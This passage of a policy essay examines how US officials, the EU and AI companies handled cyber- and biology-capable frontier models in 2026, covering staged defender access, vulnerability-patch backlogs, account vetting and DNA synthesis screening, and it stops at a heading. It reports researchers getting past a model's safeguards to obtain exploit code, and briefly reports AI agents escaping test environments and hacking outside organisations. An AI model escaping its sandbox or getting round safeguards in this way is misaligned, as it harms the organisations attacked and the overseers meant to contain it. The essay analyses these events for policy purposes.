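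The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask whether a model's hacking ability is strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also rules out using this procedure as a basis for mandatory licensing.

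Most of this is guided diffusion. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

The 30 days could work against these aims if only the government has the model, because developers of open-weight models keep working during that time. If they need five months to match a new model, and officials spend the first month testing it, hospitals and banks have four months to use it before attackers can download an equivalent.

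Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is also classified. Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but the reason for keeping the rules of the procedure secret is less clear. The White House still hadn't released those rules on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public can't judge whether the reviews make anyone safer.

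At the end of September, the White House followed up with another executive order and an agreement with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

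### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The administration had already used much stronger powers by then. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone.

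The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive then met White House officials, and Trump approved the restriction soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

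Anthropic replied that the finding gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. They included one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government couldn't switch off.

Security specialists mostly agreed with the company. Alex Stamos is a Stanford University expert and an executive at Corridor, an AI security company, and he used to run security at Facebook. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the restriction. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He added that if the administration wanted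 to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Moussouris, who had helped rewrite the Wassenaar rules, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. But the critics' main claim is easy to check by giving other models the same task, and officials published nothing to contradict it. The government's best defence is that it had to act before it knew how serious the problem was. One successful way around the safeguards might have been a sign of worse ones, and access to a closed model can be restored later.

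That could justify a short suspension while experts ran tests, but it doesn't explain a rule based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital lost access. The restriction also met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention.

Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. Months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the restriction was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

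The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back online the next day, after almost three weeks offline. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of problems. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so legitimate users were still affected after the restriction ended.

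The American defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. That was roughly a tenth of the lead they had before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials responded. The government wanted time to evaluate the model and was more broadly concerned that the hacking abilities of new models could reach criminals or hostile states.

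OpenAI cooperated but objected to making this routine. It argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. The company called the arrangement a short-term step while the government worked out the procedure that Trump had ordered.

The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had planned about two more weeks of testing by human experts anyway, so the government's request may not have delayed the release much.

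Critics worried more about the method than the delay. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Ball also complained about the lack of consistent rules. Because there were no published criteria and no way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and a company that depends on their approval may hesitate to criticise them. The executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing under its own procedure, but the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic under export law, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a voluntary request as more than voluntary.

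Both episodes show that a government can restrict a closed model almost immediately. Each time, officials had to deal with only one company, which controlled every copy in use. That put them in a much stronger position than the US government was in with PGP.

### Attacks that never happened

Nobody observes the attacks that a restriction prevents. If free access to Fable 5 would have led to an average of two catastrophic attacks a year, the expected number in the 18 days before the government lifted its controls would have been about 0.1, with a 91% chance of no attack even without the restriction. A June without attacks therefore doesn't show that the restriction worked, or that it was unnecessary.

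The outcome of a longer restriction depends less on chance, but there is also more time for other changes to affect it. The small number of nuclear states could be due to the treaty, to American alliances or to the cost of a weapons programme, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too gloomy. The encryption controls may also have had benefits that remain secret. Intelligence agencies could have read some important messages in the 1990s because a target used weak software, and they would have had little reason to tell anyone.

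Some of the harm from restrictions is also invisible. No one knows how many software flaws defenders would have found with Mythos 5 during the two weeks they couldn't use it, or whether an attacker later used one of those flaws.

Governments can at least measure what defenders do with a delay. Before restricting a model for six months, officials could say how many hospitals they expect to repair their systems in that time, and afterward publish how many did. The count wouldn't prove that anyone was safer, but it would give officials better evidence than the absence of disasters when they decide whether to renew the restriction.

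### Permanent powers

Legislation could make restrictions on dual-use technology less improvised. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

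The bill would reduce misuse mainly by stopping American companies from building more capable models that attackers might use. It couldn't withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and these can already carry out complete attacks on small simulated networks. If Chinese companies kept building more capable models, American defenders might eventually depend on foreign models that attackers could use too. The Free Beacon makes a similar objection to another Sanders bill, which would ban building more computing power for AI. A pause that China also joined would avoid much of this problem, but somebody would have to verify compliance.

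EU law already gives the European Commission some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Because these powers are written into law, they are closer than the American actions of June to the process Anthropic said it wanted.

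The Commission can apply them to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. A ban there would stop Europeans from using a model that was still available elsewhere, and it would have little effect on an attacker in another country.

The law's first major test may concern accidents instead of misuse. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and that the Commission therefore has no authority over such tests. The dispute also matters for misuse, because its outcome could determine whether European officials can examine a dangerous model before its release or only afterwards.

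## What happened when companies gave defenders access first

AI companies can hold back a model without a government order. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI and Google have since started similar programmes. These programmes are the closest thing so far to a real test of guided diffusion. Early results show that defenders are finding flaws much faster than they can fix them.

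### How a staged release works

A company usually gives access first to a small group of users whose software many other people depend on. It checks who they are, asks what they want to do with the model and monitors how they use it. More people get access later, often in tiers, and the tiers that permit more dangerous work have stricter checks and fewer users. The general public gets access last, to a version with filters against the riskiest requests.

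Anthropic reached that last stage in two months. From 7 April, only its partners could use Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released Fable 5, with filters that blocked most dual-use hacking work, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted defenders.

A company can also give people a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code. The customer receives flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic has been working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. This is probably the safest way to reach very many defenders, though it suits routine scanning better than open-ended research.

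### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

By then, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the mistake.

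In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four ratings. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare or communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack on that one organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

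Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close sooner than that, by mid-September.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious, so the model raised few false alarms but often overrated the severity of the flaws it found.

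If the proportion is the same among the unchecked flaws, the 6,202 include almost 3,900 serious ones. That estimate is rough because the reviewers may have checked the most convincing reports first.

Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it considered serious to the projects' maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Not all of the 530 had been through an outside check, because some maintainers asked to see findings straight away.

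It was still early, since maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic had also missed some patches that were released without an announcement. But the company acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. Many are volunteers, and they were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

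Later figures show that the backlog kept growing. The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
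| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched just over three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

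The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Nobody outside the projects had checked 3,225 of the reported flaws, so some may not be real, and maintainers may decide that others aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also removed many duplicates before publishing the November totals, so the comparison with May is inexact (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The backlog is probably still large, because reports outnumbered patches by more than six to one.

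Checking the findings also takes a lot of work. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because the company and its partners couldn't process them any faster. Tens of thousands of suspected flaws hadn't had any outside review.

Writing a patch doesn't seem to be the slow part. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably includes only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies that scanned their own code with Opus 4.7, a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign paid engineers to the work instead of persuading a volunteer in another organisation to do it.

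Outsiders can check only part of this record. A few weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories while its public list still showed only 27 fixed flaws. Anthropic doesn't name a flaw on the list until its confidentiality period ends, which may explain the difference. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the public relying on Anthropic's own totals for months at a time.

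A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation. By November, seven months after Glasswing began, 88% of the flaws reported to maintainers were still unpatched, and attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. The delay gave defenders time to make hundreds of repairs in open-source software, and the partners presumably made many more in their own. But it ended before maintainers had patched most of the reported open-source flaws.

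Anthropic has shifted some of its support towards repairs. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate the process. OpenAI founded a similar project, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits. Credits for using a model will be of limited help if there are too few people who know a project well enough to approve a change to it.

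### Three tiers of access

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, could never have reached that many through individual invitations. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

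| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

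Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations must prove they exist, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. Organisations applying for the upper two tiers must also run background checks. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, the top tier, and members of Glasswing move to that tier.

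No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' activity to look for abuse, but some organisations are exempt. The exemption presumably matters to companies with secrets to protect, though it makes misuse from their accounts harder to investigate.

The tiers improve on an invitation list because applicants can see what they need to qualify. But approvals are slow where demand is highest. In October, Anthropic warned that decisions on Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks.

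### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red is for people who have permission to test systems by attacking them, and it includes models OpenAI has trained specifically for security. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires individual members to log in with a physical security key.

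On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that a select group of Red customers got it first and that all Red customers would get it within weeks. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking ability, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set, a sensible precaution after several models attacked real organisations during tests over the summer.

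Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, of which 588 were previously unknown. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview in the spring. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the result suggests that a stronger model can find many flaws that remain after a clean-up with a weaker one. If so, defenders would need early access to each new generation of models.

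Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

### Trusted access for biology

Anthropic has begun to do the same for biology. In September, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program together with Mythos 5.1, as Liu describes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Approved users face fewer biology restrictions. The cyber and biology programmes are separate, so a security engineer with the highest level of cyber access still faces the ordinary biology filters.

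Trusted access can help vaccine researchers who keep running into those filters. But a head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has no fix as quick as a software patch.

Vetting is also harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can ask a security tester for proof of permission to attack a particular system, but much biological research is dual-use even when everyone involved is honest. The five scientists whom Anthropic banned in 2026 worked at real institutions. An identity check might have caught them because they had hidden their location, but a similar scientist in a permitted country would pass it.

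### What filters cost legitimate users

People without trusted access have to work around the filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from all the leading models.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

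| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose these requests because they are risky, so it mostly intended the public model to score low on them. The table doesn't show how often ordinary defensive work gets blocked. Blue access barely helps with the most sensitive tasks, because the model itself still refuses them even though Blue users are exempt from OpenAI's separate filters.

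The security company SpecterOps, one of OpenAI's early customers, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI selected that testimonial, and the new model was also better trained, so fewer refusals may explain only part of the gain.

Approval doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program that its filters may still block work that their tier allows.

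### Anthropic's release pause

Filters can also be too weak. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with deliberately broad filters, which may have been nearly finished when it wrote that. Amazon's researchers soon got past them, and the US government restricted the model in response.

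In November, Anthropic found that its classifiers for detecting misuse had again fallen behind and were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and had pushed back some launches, until it improved the classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

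Some reports confused this release pause with a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers the training delay. The release pause has no end date and depends on the filters.

Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next AI model is a good example of a company giving something up for safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the decision came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares jumped on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do the business much harm.

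The pause on general release would be more convincing if outsiders knew what standard the filters have to meet. Without a public standard, Anthropic could end the pause because the filters had improved or because a competitor had released something better, and the public couldn't easily tell which. The pause also becomes less useful over time, because open-weight models will probably catch up within months. In the meantime, Anthropic can still give new models to vetted defenders.

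### Who gets protected

When access to the best model helps an organisation defend itself, the company that grants access partly decides who is safe. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on AI developers that sell security products themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

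Unless the model goes to everyone or to no one, somebody has to choose who gets it. Anthropic's first choices were reasonable, since a repair to Linux or Windows protects enormous numbers of people who never had access. They also included Google, a direct competitor. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, and an independent appeals process would help more. In April, Anthropic suggested that an outside body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

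Letting governments decide who gets access would reduce the companies' power, but it would also put foreign users at risk of being cut off abruptly, as the US government's treatment of Fable 5 showed in June. The US government already helps decide who gets Anthropic's top tier.

Small organisations tend to come last in these arrangements. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get a head start while the independent maintainers whose code they use remain exposed to automated attacks. Glasswing's figures support part of this, since the projects with the fewest staff seem to have the most trouble keeping up.

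Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to respond. Individual maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, with a decision normally due in two days. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The training and support may be the most valuable part, because a small hospital with one computer technician can't do much with a list of 400 flaws on its own.

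Defenders outside the United States also started later. Most of the launch partners were American companies, and the June expansion brought in organisations from other countries. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access. Foreign governments' access still depends on an American company, and perhaps on the US government, so they have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can take away.

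### What the companies know and others don't

Developers have a model before any of their partners do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws for several weeks before it announced Glasswing, so for a time it knew about thousands of serious weaknesses that the software's makers did not know about. A less scrupulous company could have used or sold that knowledge. Even an honest company becomes an attractive target for spies, because its records may contain details of thousands of unrepaired flaws.

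Anthropic has taken two steps that make it easier to hold the company to account. When it records a flaw, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the details. Once the details are public, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that they haven't been changed. Fingerprints can't reveal a flaw that the company never recorded. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-like access to its models. They mainly assess the models' safety, but they could also notice misuse inside the company.

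### When vetting fails

A dishonest person can pass an identity check or use someone else's account, as the French-speaking activist did with access stolen from Anthropic's customers.

The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of users. Suppose that 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and that each user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of their account. Attackers would get into about five accounts a year, and the chance of a year with no thefts would be less than 1%. They would have about 150 days of access in total if the developer took a month to notice each theft, but only five if it took a day. Fast detection can therefore make up for much of the weakness in vetting.

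If the model's weights were open, there would be no account to close. Physical security keys and access codes that expire after a few days make accounts harder to steal, but they also make the programmes more burdensome for the small organisations that most need help.

### Patches as clues

Publishing a fix for a flaw can help attackers find it, as GLM-5.3's exploits for newly fixed Firefox flaws showed. Defenders who repair more flaws therefore give attackers more clues. In the spring, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

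The standard practice is to publish a flaw's details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. For open-source software, the delay hides less than it used to, because the repaired code is public from the start and a model can compare it with the old version.

Leaving the flaws alone would be worse in most cases, since an attacker with a similar model could find them even without a patch to study. A company that can update every customer overnight should patch as fast as it can. But if the affected machines will take months to update, as in many hospitals, the people responsible for them need to protect them in other ways before the patch comes out, such as by disconnecting them from the internet.

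### No comparison group

Nobody knows how many attacks these programmes prevented. Glasswing's partners fixed a great many flaws, but attackers might never have found most of them. The dashboard counts only reports and patches.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from giving defenders this particular model early. Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but the two searches covered different versions, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later one. Anthropic points out that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, so some partners would presumably have found many of the same flaws with a public model and the same number of engineers.

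Comparing the partners with other organisations wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic picked unusually important organisations, many with excellent security teams. They might have suffered fewer break-ins than average even without the model. The comparison could also hide a real benefit. When Microsoft repairs Windows, organisations outside the programme become safer too, so the two groups look more alike.

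A developer with more qualified applicants than places could choose by lottery and compare the winners with the rest. Break-ins would be a poor measure unless the trial was large. If 5% of organisations normally suffer a serious break-in each year and early access halves that, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Glasswing had about 200 members in total. Repairs are much more common than break-ins, so a smaller trial could test whether early access helps organisations fix their most serious flaws sooner.

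## Whether biological defences can be built in time

No fix for a biological attack is as fast as a software patch, so most biological defences have to be in place beforehand. Some make dangerous pathogens harder to get, and others limit how far a disease spreads or how many people it kills. The times below for laboratory, surveillance, mask and air-quality measures are rough estimates.

| Defence | What it stops | State in late 2026 | Time to build |
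|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Orders for dangerous sequences | Mostly voluntary | October 2027 for federally funded US research, perhaps 2030 for most of the world |
| Customer checks | Buyers with no good reason to order | Common at large suppliers, patchy elsewhere | The same |
| Oversight of automated laboratories | Dangerous experiments by remote request | Mostly proposals | One to three years |
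| Disease surveillance | Unnoticed spread | Partial | Several years |
| Protective masks | Infection, especially of essential workers | Stockpiles vary widely | One to three years |
| Clean indoor air | Spread through shared air | Few buildings | A decade or more |
| Vaccines and treatments | Illness and death | Ready for some known diseases | About a year for first doses of a new vaccine, much longer for most people |

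### Checking DNA orders

Scientists routinely order DNA online, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls this the best single place to intervene. The staff and their research partners assessed more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make pieces as long as a gene. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

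Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. There is no reliable public count of how many companies screen well. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that by 2024 screening was common among major suppliers but inconsistent among smaller ones. According to IFP, several unpublished tests found that the industry's screening was too weak to stop a determined buyer. Companies have little financial reason to improve, because screening costs them money and mostly benefits other people.

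IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. In its model, low coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly above 50% or 60%. A simplified calculation gives a similar pattern. It assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, that attackers choose suppliers at random, and that half of those caught give up or get arrested while the others try again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% would lower the share of attackers who eventually succeed from 95% to 90%. Raising it from 80% to 90% would lower that share from 44% to 32%.

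The share of attackers who succeed also depends on what happens after a company catches an order. If 90% of caught attackers went no further, instead of half, 80% coverage would limit that share to about 30%. Suppliers therefore need to keep records and report suspicious orders as well as refuse them.

IFP also expects screening to deter people, and compares it to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had the device, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a car thief wants money and can look for an easier way to get it, while someone who wants to cause an epidemic may accept a high risk of arrest.

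### Checking customers

Software can cheaply compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences. Checking the customer costs more because someone has to look up their employer, publications and any sanctions. IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the cost of the check would fall from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

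Agreement is also growing about what to check. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares several recent standards and finds that they all call for verifying every customer's identity. For orders that contain a sequence of concern, the supplier should also establish that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

Customer checks work best against people with no connection to science and less well against state-backed scientists. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a shared credential that researchers could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. It would spare honest researchers from repeating the same paperwork, and it could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would notice.

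### Screening law in 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, 15 months after the deadline President Trump set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

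The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy that replaces it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both the screening software and the suppliers. This is an improvement if NIST can afford it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change but doubted that the money would arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

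The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded researchers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Companies that sell only to privately funded customers still have little reason to screen.

Publishing a list of approved suppliers may create another problem. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list, which buyers need in order to follow the rules. But IFP had warned against revealing which suppliers screen, because deterrence depends on attackers not knowing. A law that required every supplier to screen would mostly remove this conflict.

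AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill before Congress, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would require every gene synthesis company selling to US customers to screen orders, with audits and realistic tests. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, called for mandatory screening in an open letter published by FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for it too.

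Other governments are also moving slowly, as Mehta and Hopkins show:

| Place | Rules | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
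| New Zealand | A bill, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private companies too, if it passes |
| China | No national rules, though BGI and some other large suppliers screen voluntarily | Nobody |

The UK may soon go further. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported that the government planned tighter controls on gene-making technology. A British analysis cited by IFP estimates that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, for a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. Estimates like this depend on guesses about how likely a pandemic is and how many attacks screening would stop. If the true benefits were a third as large, they would still slightly exceed the costs.

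American rules can also influence suppliers elsewhere, since US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants.

According to Toner, the warning that AI could soon help novices create known pathogens had come by early 2025. The US policy will therefore take full effect about two and a half years after the warning, even though screening is one of the quicker defences to build.

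### The Microsoft study

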